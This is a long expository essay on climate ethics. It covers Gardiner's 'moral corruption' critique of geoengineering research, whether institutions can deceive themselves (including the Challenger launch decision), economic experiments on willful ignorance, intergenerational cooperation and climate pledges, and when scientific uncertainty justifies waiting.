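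Gardiner also argues that the living can help future people in ways other than geoengineering research. They could pay for a crash programme to make alternative energy very cheap, stockpile solar panels for emergency use, or set up a generous scheme for climate refugees. And if their own failure creates the emergency, they owe its victims much more than research. They might owe a large compensation fund, or even have to try risky geoengineering on themselves to spare their successors.

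A generation that started spraying sulphates could commit its successors to continuing indefinitely. Sulphates mask warming without removing the greenhouse gases, and the particles soon fall out of the air. If spraying stopped while they were masking several degrees of warming, much of that warming would return quickly, which might well be worse than a gradual rise.

He parodies the reasoning to show what is wrong with it. Climate chaos might one day force a family to fight for survival, and fighting is better than starving, so the parents should take their children out of school now and train them for combat. Most people would think these parents were evading their responsibility to help prevent the chaos.

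Freiman (2022) answers a different part of Gardiner's case, the suggestion that geoengineering might be wrong even for people who were really forced to choose between it and a worse catastrophe. Freiman argues that people in that position ought to geoengineer. He may well be right, but that leaves open whether people who still have better options may plan on their successors being forced to choose.

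Gardiner calls this fault "creative myopia". A person gives strong moral reasons for one option, though those reasons support other options even more strongly, and has ruled out the others for less important motives that the same reasons condemn. For example, a landlord who won't pay to repair a dangerous boiler might give the tenants a carbon monoxide alarm and say that their safety comes first. Safety is a good reason to provide an alarm, but a better reason to fix the boiler. Similarly, concern for future people supports some geoengineering research, but it supports deep emission cuts more strongly. Gardiner suspects that people alive today have ruled out those cuts because they don't want to pay for them.

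He links this to his prediction that each cohort of powerful people will adopt whatever climate response suits them for the rest of their lives. He calls this an "evolving shadow strategy", and thinks modest geoengineering research could be part of it. The research is cheap, later people would bear the risks of using the results, and its funders can feel they have made a serious sacrifice for posterity.

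The philosopher Christopher Preston thinks this is unfair to the researchers. In *Moral Turbulence and Geoengineering* (2013), he accepts that moral corruption is a danger but doesn't see it in the early policy discussions, where leading scientific bodies asked for much more than research. In passages that Gardiner quotes, Preston says that scientists should be taken "at their word", and that well-meaning researchers become defensive when someone suggests that they want to avoid cutting emissions. He would take the warning about corruption seriously but not let it dominate the discussion.

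Gardiner replies that he is writing about public argument, not scientists' motives. He is more concerned with those who hear the case for geoengineering, chiefly governments and their voters, just as he is more concerned with John Dashwood, who is persuaded, than with Fanny, who persuades him. A sincere scientist can make an argument that a government then uses as an excuse. Preston writes as if any lasting geoengineering scheme would need compensation for those it harmed and a plan for stopping safely. Gardiner answers that a generation intent on leaving the problem to later generations could omit both.

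This is a good defence of the scientists, but motive still matters. By Gardiner's own definition, creative myopia depends on why somebody ruled out the better options. A government that funded geoengineering research because it honestly believed deep emission cuts were politically impossible might be mistaken without being corrupt. To show corruption, Gardiner would need evidence that the government rejected those cuts mainly to spare itself or its voters the burden.

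## Can an institution deceive itself?

Gardiner claims that a generation can hide its exploitation of later generations from itself as well as from others. People can deceive themselves, for example by refusing to believe that a spouse is having an affair. It is less clear how a ministry, a company or a treaty body could, since none of them has a mind in the ordinary sense.

### Self-deception in one person

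On the traditional account, self-deceivers know the truth and intentionally get themselves to believe the opposite, as a liar does to someone else. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, describes two puzzles that result. A wife who deceived herself about her husband would have to believe both that he is faithful and that he isn't. She would also have to carry out a plan to fool herself while knowing what the plan was, which would make it hard for the plan to work.

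Defenders of the traditional account usually answer by dividing the person, either over time or into parts of the mind. *Self-Deception* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an official who destroys the records of her illegal conduct, writes false diary entries, and counts on forgetting that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent.

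Mele thinks most cases need nothing so elaborate, because wanting something to be true can bias people's thinking without their intending it. He proposes four conditions that are jointly enough for self-deception:

- The person acquires a false belief.
- She treats the relevant evidence in a biased way because of what she wants.
- This biased treatment causes the belief.
- The evidence she has at the time supports the opposite better.

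He doesn't think the last condition is necessary. Someone who looks only for welcome evidence may end up with evidence that does favour the false belief, and he would still call her self-deceived.

Mele's account draws on an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine caused a breast disease associated with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced. In another study, where the hazard was modest, the heavy-consuming women were as convinced as the others. The heavy-consuming women in the first experiment may have read the article more critically, rather than accepting it and then talking themselves out of it.

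A standard objection is that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. Mele and others answer that people are sensitive to how much they would lose by being wrong. A man who loves a certain chocolate risks little if he wrongly believes it was made without exploiting farmers, but he risks his life if he wrongly believes that his brakes work. If this is right, people should deceive themselves most easily when their mistakes would harm others instead of themselves, as is the case for Gardiner's polluting generation.

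### From one person to a ministry

In the simplest case, an institution deceives itself when many of its members share a false belief because it suits them all. The philosopher Roy Dings adds that this counts as social self-deception only if the members use one another to keep the belief going. For example, a minister and her chief scientist might each take comfort from the other's calm.

Margaret Gilbert argues instead that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to upholding it as a body. The staff of a treaty secretariat might commit in this way to the view that their temperature target is within reach. Each could then rebuke a colleague who publicly denied it, even if several had private doubts. This explains well why doubters stay silent. But if most of the staff doubted the target, the secretariat would look more like it was keeping up a pretence than deceiving itself.

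Procedures can also leave an institution with a false view. If warnings have to pass through four levels of management, and managers at each level pass on 70 percent of those they receive, only 24 percent reach the top. Each manager may have honest reasons for holding some back, and the people at the top never reject a warning. *Institutional self-deception*, a philosophy thesis from Rhodes University, argues that an institution can deceive itself even if none of its members is self-deceived, so efforts to prevent this should focus on the institution's structure and procedures.

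An institution that filters out warnings is not necessarily deceiving itself, because overworked managers would lose warnings too. On Mele's account, self-deception would also require a motive for the filtering. In an institution, this could be a reward system that promotes managers who report good news but not those who report bad news. One way to check for such a motive is to see whether good news gets lost as often as bad.

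The two puzzles about self-deception are easier to resolve for institutions than for individuals. People in one department can know something that people in another don't, and an institution can forget through staff turnover, as when officials who wrote a plan they knew was too optimistic retire and their successors believe it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has shown that a group's position can differ from its members' conclusions. This is one reply to the objection that institutional self-deception is only a metaphor because groups have no minds to deceive. For example, three engineers might have to approve a seal if the test was valid and the seal passed it. The first thinks both are true. The second thinks the test was valid but the seal failed. The third thinks the seal passed but the test was invalid. If they vote on each question separately, they find by two to one that the test was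 valid and, by the same margin, that the seal passed, so they approve it even though two of the three think it shouldn't be approved.

Deborah Tollefsen goes further in *Groups as Agents* (2015). She argues that a group really has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it successfully explains and predicts what it does.

The objection still has some force, because people often deceive themselves to escape fear or guilt, and a ministry feels neither. But its members feel both, and they design its procedures and decide whom to promote. So saying that a ministry has deceived itself can mean, without assuming a group mind, that its members' fears and rewards bias how they handle evidence together and leave the ministry with a false official position. Gardiner's claim about a generation is harder to defend this way, because a generation doesn't hold meetings or keep files. It can deceive itself only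 in the sense that many of its members do.

### Lying and willful ignorance

Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, imagines the chief executive of a car company who correctly suspects that his managers are falsifying emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to mention the matter again.

This is willful ignorance. In Sarch's basic account, a willfully ignorant person seriously suspects that something is true and deliberately fails to take reasonable steps to find out. The executive isn't lying about the fraud, since he doesn't know of it, and he hasn't convinced himself that the tests are honest, as a self-deceived man would have. Lynch argues in *Willful ignorance and self-deception* (2016) that willful ignorance and self-deception are distinct psychological kinds, although people regularly treat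 the first as a form of the second.

Philosophers disagree about whether the suspicion is necessary. Wieland (2017), in *Willful Ignorance*, thinks it isn't. On his account, an ancient slaveholder was willfully ignorant if she could and should have considered her slaves' suffering but didn't because it was inconvenient. The inconvenience can vary. The head of a bank may not want to know how it makes its profits because he wants them to continue, and a university administrator may refuse to investigate a harassment complaint because she failed to prevent the harassment. A treaty body that has a long record of failure to defend is more like the administrator.

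Sarch requires suspicion because courts treat willful ignorance as a substitute for knowledge, and he doubts that mere carelessness could ever be as blameworthy as acting knowingly. He accepts that the broader notion may be suitable for moral criticism, so the disagreement matters mostly for punishment.

Courts usually justify treating willful ignorance as knowledge by claiming that the two are equally culpable. To test this, Sarch compares two people who commit the same offence in the same circumstances, one knowing the crucial fact and the other willfully ignorant of it. He defends the claim only for cases where the ignorance itself is sufficiently culpable, as Webster (2021) explains. Sarch also argues that when employees culpably keep information from others in a company, courts may treat the company as having known it. His subject is mainly US federal criminal law, which does not govern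 treaty bodies. Still, his reasoning suggests that ignorance is a poor excuse for leaders who made sure nobody would inform them.

Different people can repeat the same false claim in each of these states of mind. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, points to complicated interactions between the two, which seem to distort what groups believe as well as what individuals do. For example, a press officer might invent a reassuring figure, and a minister who likes it might then repeat it sincerely.

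### How denial spreads: Bénabou's model

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) uses an economic model to explain how denial could spread through a group even if every member responds rationally to incentives. In the model, everyone in a shared project sees the same good or bad news about it. Each person then chooses, consciously or not, whether to keep bad news in mind or put it out of mind, and decides whether to go on working. The results come later, and until then people feel hope or dread in proportion to the results they expect. Denial therefore lets them feel hopeful, but it also keeps them working on something they should have dropped.

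Suppose five directors run a venture that has an 80 percent chance of being sound. A director who continues to back it loses 1 in effort. Each backer adds 2 to every director's eventual payoff if the venture is sound and subtracts 2 if it is unsound. Each director also feels hope or dread worth a quarter of the payoff they expect. The directors then receive bad news, which means the venture is unsound.

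If the other four directors face the news, they stop. The fifth gets 0 if she stops too. If she ignores the news, she spends 1 on effort and loses another 2, but gains 2.5 from hope, because she expects the payoff of 10 that five backers of a sound venture would bring. Her total is −0.5, so she is better off facing the news.

If the other four ignore the bad news, she loses 8 because of them, whatever she does. If she faces the news, she also suffers 2 worth of dread, for a total of −10. If she ignores it too, she spends 1 and her loss rises to 10, but she gains 1.5 worth of hope, for a total of −9.5. Her hope is smaller than before because she knows she tends to suppress bad news, so remembering good news makes her only 80 percent sure that the venture is sound.

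| | She faces the news | She ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| The other four face it | 0 | −0.5 |
| The other four ignore it | −10 | −9.5 |

The same five people could therefore settle into either honesty or denial. By ignoring the news, her colleagues make the truth worse for her, which gives her more reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

The effect reverses when other people's denial does some good. Suppose two friends are raising money for a village hall that both will use, with the same odds of good news and the same weight on hope. Effort lowers a friend's own payoff by 4.25 and adds 5 to both friends' payoffs if donors are generous, or 2 if they are mean. If one friend faces the bad news that donors are mean and gives up, the other gets 0 by doing the same and 0.25 by ignoring the news. If the first ignores it and carries on, the second gets 2.5 by facing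 it and 2.25 by ignoring it. Both calculations assume that the second friend completely trusts her memory of good news. One friend's optimism makes the truth easier for the other to bear, so denial by one discourages denial by the other. Once both allow for their own habit of forgetting, each faces bad news about 73 percent of the time in the model's equilibrium.

Denial harms the board's directors even when the news is good. An honest director who hears good news gets hope worth 2.5, but a director on a denying board can't fully trust the news and gets only 1.5. Averaged over good and bad news, being on the denying board leaves each director 2.7 worse off. Yet a colleague who brings up bad news after everyone has committed only takes away their hope, so they may refuse to listen or even punish her. This is why Bénabou favours protecting whistle-blowers and appointing devil's advocates in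 advance.

He also finds that denial can spread from the top down. A worker may lose her job if her manager ignores a warning, while the manager loses little if the worker works too hard on a doomed project. When this imbalance is large enough, a manager who denies bad news leads the workers to deny it too.

Bénabou expects denial to be most common in ventures that involve complex new technology and a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily leave. He mentions global warming as a problem nobody can escape. But in the boardroom example, denial spreads only because each director's denial harms the others. If all the harm fell on people not yet born, and the directors didn't care about them, one director's denial would not change how the others felt about the truth. The model therefore better explains shared denial about a nuclear war or pandemic that could kill the members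 themselves. To explain denial about damage centuries away, it would have to include some other source of pain, such as guilt.

### Hypocrisy and the Challenger launch

An institution can look self-deceived when it is responding to several audiences. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson distinguishes between what organisations say, decide and do. A government might give campaigners a speech about the climate emergency, set a 2050 target for parliament, and grant an oil company a drilling licence. Brunsson argues that talk and decisions can compensate for action in the opposite direction, so adopting a target may make action less likely because it satisfies the people who were demanding action.

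This comes very close to a shadow solution. It requires no false belief, since the speechwriter and the licensing official may each know what the other does. Brunsson does not see it as only a vice, because an organisation facing incompatible demands may need some hypocrisy to survive.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something different at NASA. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew members, after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They analysed it, concluded there was still a margin of safety, and kept flying. As more damage appeared, they came to accept more of it. Vaughan calls this "the normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

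The night before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, advised against launching below 12°C (53°F), the coldest temperature they had experience with. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which included damage on a warm flight as well as a cold one. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the objection.

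Records from earlier flights already supported the engineers' worry. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, later compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones, which nobody had done on the night before the launch. O-rings had shown heat damage or leakage on all four flights at 17°C or below, but on only three of the twenty at 19°C or above.

Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. After studying thousands of pages of documents and interviews, she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that years of small, reasoned decisions had made the danger seem normal. The Rogers Commission was harsher on Thiokol's managers, concluding that they reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

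Whether this was self-deception depends on which reading is right. If the managers applied their usual standards honestly, they made a terrible error, as Vaughan's account describes, and motive contributed only indirectly, through years of pressure to keep flying. If they lowered their standards because they wanted to launch, the case meets Mele's second condition. Thiokol's engineers later testified that contractors normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that this time they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. Their testimony favours the second reading, at least for the final evening.

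### Evidence that could separate them

Internal records can help because people have less reason to keep up appearances in private. Suppose a ministry runs a flood exercise in which the pumps fail, leaves its plans unchanged, and tells the public that the country is well prepared. The exercise report shows that the ministry had the evidence. To find out why it did nothing, an investigator would need to know what happened to the report:

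| What the minutes and memos record | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ministers accepted the result and decided to conceal it | Lying |
| The minister suspected a bad result and asked not to see the report | Willful ignorance |
| Ministers dismissed the exercise as unrealistic, having praised a similar one that went well | Self-deception |
| The report never got past a junior manager | Filtering, which may or may not have a motive |

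Historians and courts have used company papers this way to establish what oil firms knew about global warming, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined records of pandemic exercises.

Documents are limited evidence of self-deception, because people who expect an inquiry write careful memos, and an optimistic memo might be an honest mistake. The double standard in the table's third row is better evidence, because honest people can underestimate a danger but should not change their standards for a good test depending on the result.

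How people invest their own money can show what they believe better than what they write at work. Bénabou cites research by Cheng and colleagues on managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. Since they were risking their own money, they probably did not know that the market was about to collapse.

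At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved out of it. But a jury later convicted Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, of fraud and insider trading. The employees' holdings can't show that Enron deceived itself, because some of its leaders were deceiving the employees.

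## What do experiments show about chosen ignorance, deferred costs and non-binding pledges?

Experiments can test whether changing one feature of a decision changes what people choose. Participants, who are ordinary people, get small sums of money and a choice that affects somebody else. Experimenters then vary one feature at random, such as whether the harm is visible or who gets the benefit. Nobody can rerun a ministry's decision this way.

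### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) paired students anonymously and let one of each pair, the "dictator", choose between two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the other student $1, while option B paid them $5 each. Among dictators who could see all the payments, 74 percent chose B, giving up $1 so that the other student would get $4 more.

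Other dictators saw only their own payments. They knew that there was an even chance that the other student's payments had been swapped, which would make A the better option for both:

| | Dictator gets | Other student gets, if their interests conflict | Other student gets, if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The dictators could click a button, at no cost, to find out which version they were in. About half didn't. When interests conflicted, only 37 percent of dictators chose B. Those who had looked were as generous as before, with 75 percent choosing B, but everyone who had not looked took the $6. Since the dictators knew there was an even chance of doing harm, not looking seems to be willful ignorance even under Sarch's definition, which requires a serious suspicion.

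Some of them might just have been too lazy to click. To test this, Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had dictators open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. They also hid each dictator's choice from the experimenters. Even so, 53 percent chose not to know, and when interests conflicted, the share choosing B fell from 78 percent to 22 percent. But the sample was tiny, with 54 students, only half of them dictators.

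The pooled evidence is much stronger. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 results from experiments of this kind, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. Forty percent of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it.

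This fall in generosity matters more than the 40 percent. If only selfish people avoided the information, total generosity would not change, because they would have behaved selfishly anyway. Some people must therefore be willing to give when they know the facts, but prefer not to know them. Vu and colleagues think the evidence fits people looking for excuses that let them keep a good opinion of themselves. Inattention could also produce some of this pattern, because people who ignore the button without much thought also stay uninformed.

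The setting also makes a large difference. When Jo Thori Lind, Karine Nyborg and Anna Pauls (2019) ran a charity version of the game, 78 percent of participants chose to look, and the option of ignorance did not significantly increase selfishness. A ministry may find it harder than a student to stay ignorant, because scientists and journalists send it unsolicited warnings, though it can still decline to commission a study.

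### Costs passed to the next group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) uses a game to study how people pass costs on to later generations. Five people form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for five new people. If they take more, it does not refill and all later generations get nothing. After each generation, there is an 80 percent chance that another will follow.

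As in Gardiner's Pure Intergenerational Problem, a purely selfish player would take all 20 units. Yet 68 percent of players took no more than their fair share of 10, and most pools were still exhausted. Of 18 games that continued to a second generation, only 4 had a full pool to pass on, and none did by the fourth generation.

In most groups, a minority of members caused the loss of the pool. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is lost. If each person independently has a 68 percent chance of taking a fair share, all five will do so only about 15 percent of the time, but at least three will do so about 81 percent of the time. This suggests letting the majority decide.

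In another version, each player proposed an amount and everybody received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Voting restrained the greedy players and reassured those who would hold back only if others did. The share of players proposing 10 units or fewer rose to 88 percent.

The vote had to bind everyone, because many pools failed when it bound only three of the five players and the other two could take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' actual decisions to simulate 10,000 pools over 15 generations. About 84 percent survived when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5 percent when it bound only three.

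These results are evidence against the assumption that a generation as a whole wants to exploit its successors. Most players were willing to sacrifice for strangers who could never repay them, and lacked only a rule to stop the others. In 2026, researchers took the game into the field and compared generations of one person with generations of three people who chose at the same time. They similarly found that poor coordination within a generation can ruin the resource even when its members care about the future.

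But voting works only if a majority already cares enough. Five selfish voters would empty the pool immediately. Hauser's players were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taking only a fair share cost them just 50 cents or so of a possible $1 bonus. The majority might well shrink if restraint cost each person a tenth of their income.

Hauser and colleagues also found that more democratic countries had more sustainable energy policies, across 128 countries and after controlling for income, inequality, corruption and several other factors. This correlation is much weaker evidence than the game, because democracies differ from other countries in many ways besides voting.

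### When other people get the reward

Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013) tested deferred benefits with a game about preventing dangerous climate change. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a "climate account", which paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If the group reached €120, each player earned a further €45. If it fell short, the players had a 90 percent chance of losing that reward.

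The researchers varied what happened to the €45. Some groups would receive it the next day and others after seven weeks. In the remaining groups, it would go towards planting oak trees, which would benefit people decades later. Hauert (2015), in *Honour, Shame and Climate Change*, gives the number of groups that succeeded, and the Max Planck Society's release *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the average payments:

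| Reward | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid in per group |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 11 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

Chance could easily explain the difference between one day and seven weeks (P = 0.19), but almost certainly doesn't explain the difference between the cash and tree groups (P = 0.0005).

Delay is only part of the explanation, however, because replacing cash with oak trees also changed who benefited. When the reward was cash, players who each paid €20 into a successful group ended with €65, while players in a group that paid nothing could expect only €44.50. Cooperating was therefore in their own interest if enough others joined in. When the reward was trees, paying €20 left a player with €20 instead of €40. Separating the effect of delay from the effect of who benefits would have required another set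 of groups whose reward went to strangers the next day.

Manfred Milinski, who led the research, called the result "a disaster". Jacquet was more hopeful in *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (2013). One of the tree groups reached €116. All the players were anonymous and could not reward or punish one another, yet the average player in the tree groups still gave up €9.50 for trees.

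In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found that people cooperated less when future generations received the benefit, and that messages appealing to people's desire to leave a positive legacy partly offset this loss.

### Pledges, review and shame

Under pledge and review, the system used in the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and the others examine its progress. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this in a game where groups chose a collective target, players announced non-binding individual pledges, and everyone then decided how much to contribute. In some versions, players could review one another's behaviour.

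Review was more likely to change the targets and pledges than the contributions. Where it did raise average contributions, Barrett and Dannenberg describe the effect as relatively small. Review could therefore make an agreement look better without making it much more effective. Suppose review leads a group to raise its pledges from 50 to 70 but its contributions only from 40 to 42. An observer who saw only the pledges would think the group had improved by 40 percent, but its contributions would have risen by only 5 percent and would fall further short of its pledges than before.

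Other forms of pledging have worked better. In a model by the economist Bård Harstad, each party proposes its own contribution, and all parties must then accept the whole set. Researchers who tested a simplified version in 2021 found that it made groups more efficient in every setting they tried. They suggest that people who cooperate only if others do can use it to find out, at no risk, whether the others are willing. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had no such protection, because anyone could pledge generously and then contribute little.

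Ratchets, which forbid parties to lower their commitments over time, can backfire. Marius Alt and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Minimum Contributions to Counteract the Ratchet Effect in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, found that such a rule was detrimental in their game, probably because people start low when they know they can't later give less. As a remedy, Alt and colleagues examined a minimum contribution that applies to everyone from the start.

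Shame can increase contributions, at least among people who know one another. In an earlier experiment that Hauert describes, groups of six students from the same class could invest $1 of their own money in each of twelve rounds. The experimenters doubled the total and shared it equally, so a student got back only 33 cents of each dollar invested. In some groups, the experimenters would reveal the two least generous players after the tenth round, and in others the two most generous. Both arrangements raised contributions by about 50 percent.

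The prospect of exposure seems more useful than exposure itself. In the last round, players who had been shamed gave 15 cents on average, compared with 33 cents for those who stayed anonymous and 55 cents for those who had been honoured. Some of this gap must reflect existing differences between the players, because the experimenters exposed those who had given least. Still, the shamed players did not become generous. A government that has already been embarrassed and has little reputation left to protect may also be hard to shame again.

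### Does a weak measure displace a strong one?

A shadow solution would do more harm if it also reduced demand for something better, as Brunsson's account of organisations suggests it would.

In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) tested whether offering a nudge reduces support for a carbon tax. A nudge is a measure that steers people's choices without restricting them or changing prices much. Theirs would enrol households in green electricity plans unless they opted out. In six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, participants were less supportive of the tax when the nudge was also available. Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When participants were told how small its effect would be, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax, and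 people still liked it.

So the way leaders present a weak measure may matter as much as its weakness. A minister who says that a scheme will deliver 2 percent of the necessary cuts may do little harm to support for the remaining cuts, but calling the scheme a historic breakthrough may do much more.

People's own efforts can have the same effect as a nudge. For *Household Behaviour Crowds Out Support for Climate Change Policy When Sufficient Progress Is Perceived*, Seth Werfel (2017) surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan and asked a random selection of them to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Those asked were less likely than the rest to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more. He thinks reporting these actions made them feel that enough was already happening.

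Later results are mixed. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) found that focusing on personal sustainable behavior rarely hinders support for climate policy and can boost it. In an experiment with nearly 4,000 Americans, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues (2025) found that teaching people which personal choices cut emissions most made them more willing to make those choices, but less committed to collective action such as voting and protest.

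Technological fixes do not always displace other efforts either. Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz (2016) told some German participants about the sulphate spraying Crutzen discussed. Learning about it did not make the participants spend less on carbon offsets.

A weak measure can therefore reduce support for a stronger one, but not reliably. Most of these researchers also measured what people said they would support minutes after reading about a policy. Any loss of support may be temporary, since a voter who is satisfied with a nudge may want a tax again after a summer of floods.

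### From players to governments

Small stakes are the most obvious reason for caution. Hauser and colleagues point out that in several standard games, online workers have behaved much like laboratory participants playing for about ten times as much. This suggests that paying people $1 does not make the results meaningless. But a government that closes its coal mines may lose an election, which is a far larger stake than even $10.

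The participants also differ from the people who run governments. Most were students or online workers, and Hauser and colleagues excluded nearly half of their recruits for failing questions about the rules. Choices in such games can still reflect how people behave outside them. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) found that Brazilian shrimp fishers who cooperated more in a laboratory game used traps with larger holes, which let young shrimp escape. This supports using games to study individuals who share a resource, although climate ministers, unlike these fishers, act for a cabinet, a party and millions of voters.

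Hauser's voting experiments showed that institutions can make a generous population behave selfishly or restrain a selfish minority. The share of generous players in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to what a government will do. Comparisons between rules are more useful, because the same kinds of people behaved very differently depending on whether a vote bound them. But real states, unlike Hauser's players, can refuse to join the vote or leave afterwards.

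The games also simplify the danger. Players knew exactly how much they had to contribute or leave in the pool, and they could lose only a modest sum. Someone who would gamble with €45 might be far more careful with a risk of nuclear war, or might avoid thinking about it, as people sometimes do in Bénabou's model when the truth is painful enough.

None of these experiments tested a complete shadow solution, in which people adopt a weak agreement, praise it and feel that they have done their part. Experimenters could test one by asking some groups to set a weak target and publicly celebrate it, and others to set the same target without comment. They could then offer every group a binding rule that would protect later players. If the groups that had celebrated rejected the rule more often, this would be direct evidence that self-congratulation can help to stop people from strengthening a weak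 agreement.

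## When is scientific uncertainty a good reason to wait?

Gardiner counts unreasonable doubt among the strategies that contribute to moral corruption, which implies that some doubt is reasonable. Governments can't spend heavily on every danger someone describes, and waiting for better information may help them avoid an expensive mistake. Whether waiting makes sense depends mainly on what a government can expect to learn and what it loses in the meantime.

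### The value of keeping options open

Two economics papers set out the case for waiting in 1974: Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. They showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden downside when better information is on its way. A government that waits to build a dam can still build it next year, but once it floods the valley, it can't restore it if botanists later discover that a valuable plant grew there. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later.

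Arrow and Fisher wanted to protect nature from hasty development, but the same reasoning can support delaying that protection, because a government can't recover the money it spent on a sea wall that turns out to be unnecessary.

Suppose that acting now against a possible danger costs 10. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real, which has a chance of 0.3. Acting late costs 14, but it has to pay this only if the danger is real:

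| | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, with no lasting harm | 14 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Wait, with lasting harm of 30 | 44 | 0 | 13.2 |

Waiting is clearly better if it does no lasting harm. But if a real danger would also cause irreversible harm of 30 during the delay, acting now is better. The two options are equally good when that harm is about 19.

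Waiting is also worthwhile only if the government learns something. Suppose research has a chance *r* of settling the question, and that otherwise the danger is serious enough for the government to act late anyway. If the delay does no lasting harm, the expected cost of waiting is 4.2*r* + 14(1 − *r*), or 14 − 9.8*r*. This is less than 10, the cost of acting now, only if *r* is above about 0.41. A government that waits without doing any research may spend 14 instead of 10.

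Several features of climate change make waiting harmful. Gardiner points out that its effects lag behind emissions, so by the time people realise that things are bad, they are already committed to much worse. By 2000, the world had warmed by 0.6°C, and past emissions had committed it to at least another 0.5°C. Delay also gives companies time to build more fossil-fuel power stations and pipelines, which makes it harder to change later. But technology may get cheaper, so acting later could cost less. Solar panels did get much cheaper, though partly because governments subsidised early buyers instead of waiting.

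The example also shows how an honest calculation can become buck-passing. Irreversible harm accounts for 9 of the 13.2 expected cost of waiting. If all of that harm falls on later generations and the government counts only the living, the expected cost appears to be 4.2, and waiting looks like the better choice however large the harm is.

### When more doubt is a reason to act

Scientific uncertainty about a danger can strengthen the case for preventing it, though people often assume that it weakens the case. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) show in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* that greater uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions means greater expected damage, if each extra degree of warming does more harm than the last.

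If damage equals the square of the warming in degrees, a certain 3 degrees of warming causes 9 units of damage. An even chance of 2 or 4 degrees has the same average warming but an expected damage of 10, because the extra degree in the bad case adds more damage than the missing degree in the good case removes. With an even chance of 1 or 5 degrees, the expected damage rises to 13.

This argument has two limits. First, if damage stopped rising at 9 because there was nothing left to lose, an even chance of 2 or 4 degrees would do 6.5 on average, less than the 9 from a certain 3 degrees. This could matter for existential risks, where the worst outcome is total loss. Second, wider uncertainty makes information more valuable, so it can strengthen the case for research as well as the case for action.

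The economist Martin Weitzman took the argument further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) by considering "fat tails", in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. If the loss keeps doubling while its chance halves, from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 to a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 2,000 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. With a thin tail, the chances eventually fall so fast that the worst cases add almost nothing.

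Weitzman argued that scientists have too little data on extreme warming to rule out a fat tail. He combined this with a standard assumption that welfare losses grow without limit as people's consumption approaches zero, which implies that society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

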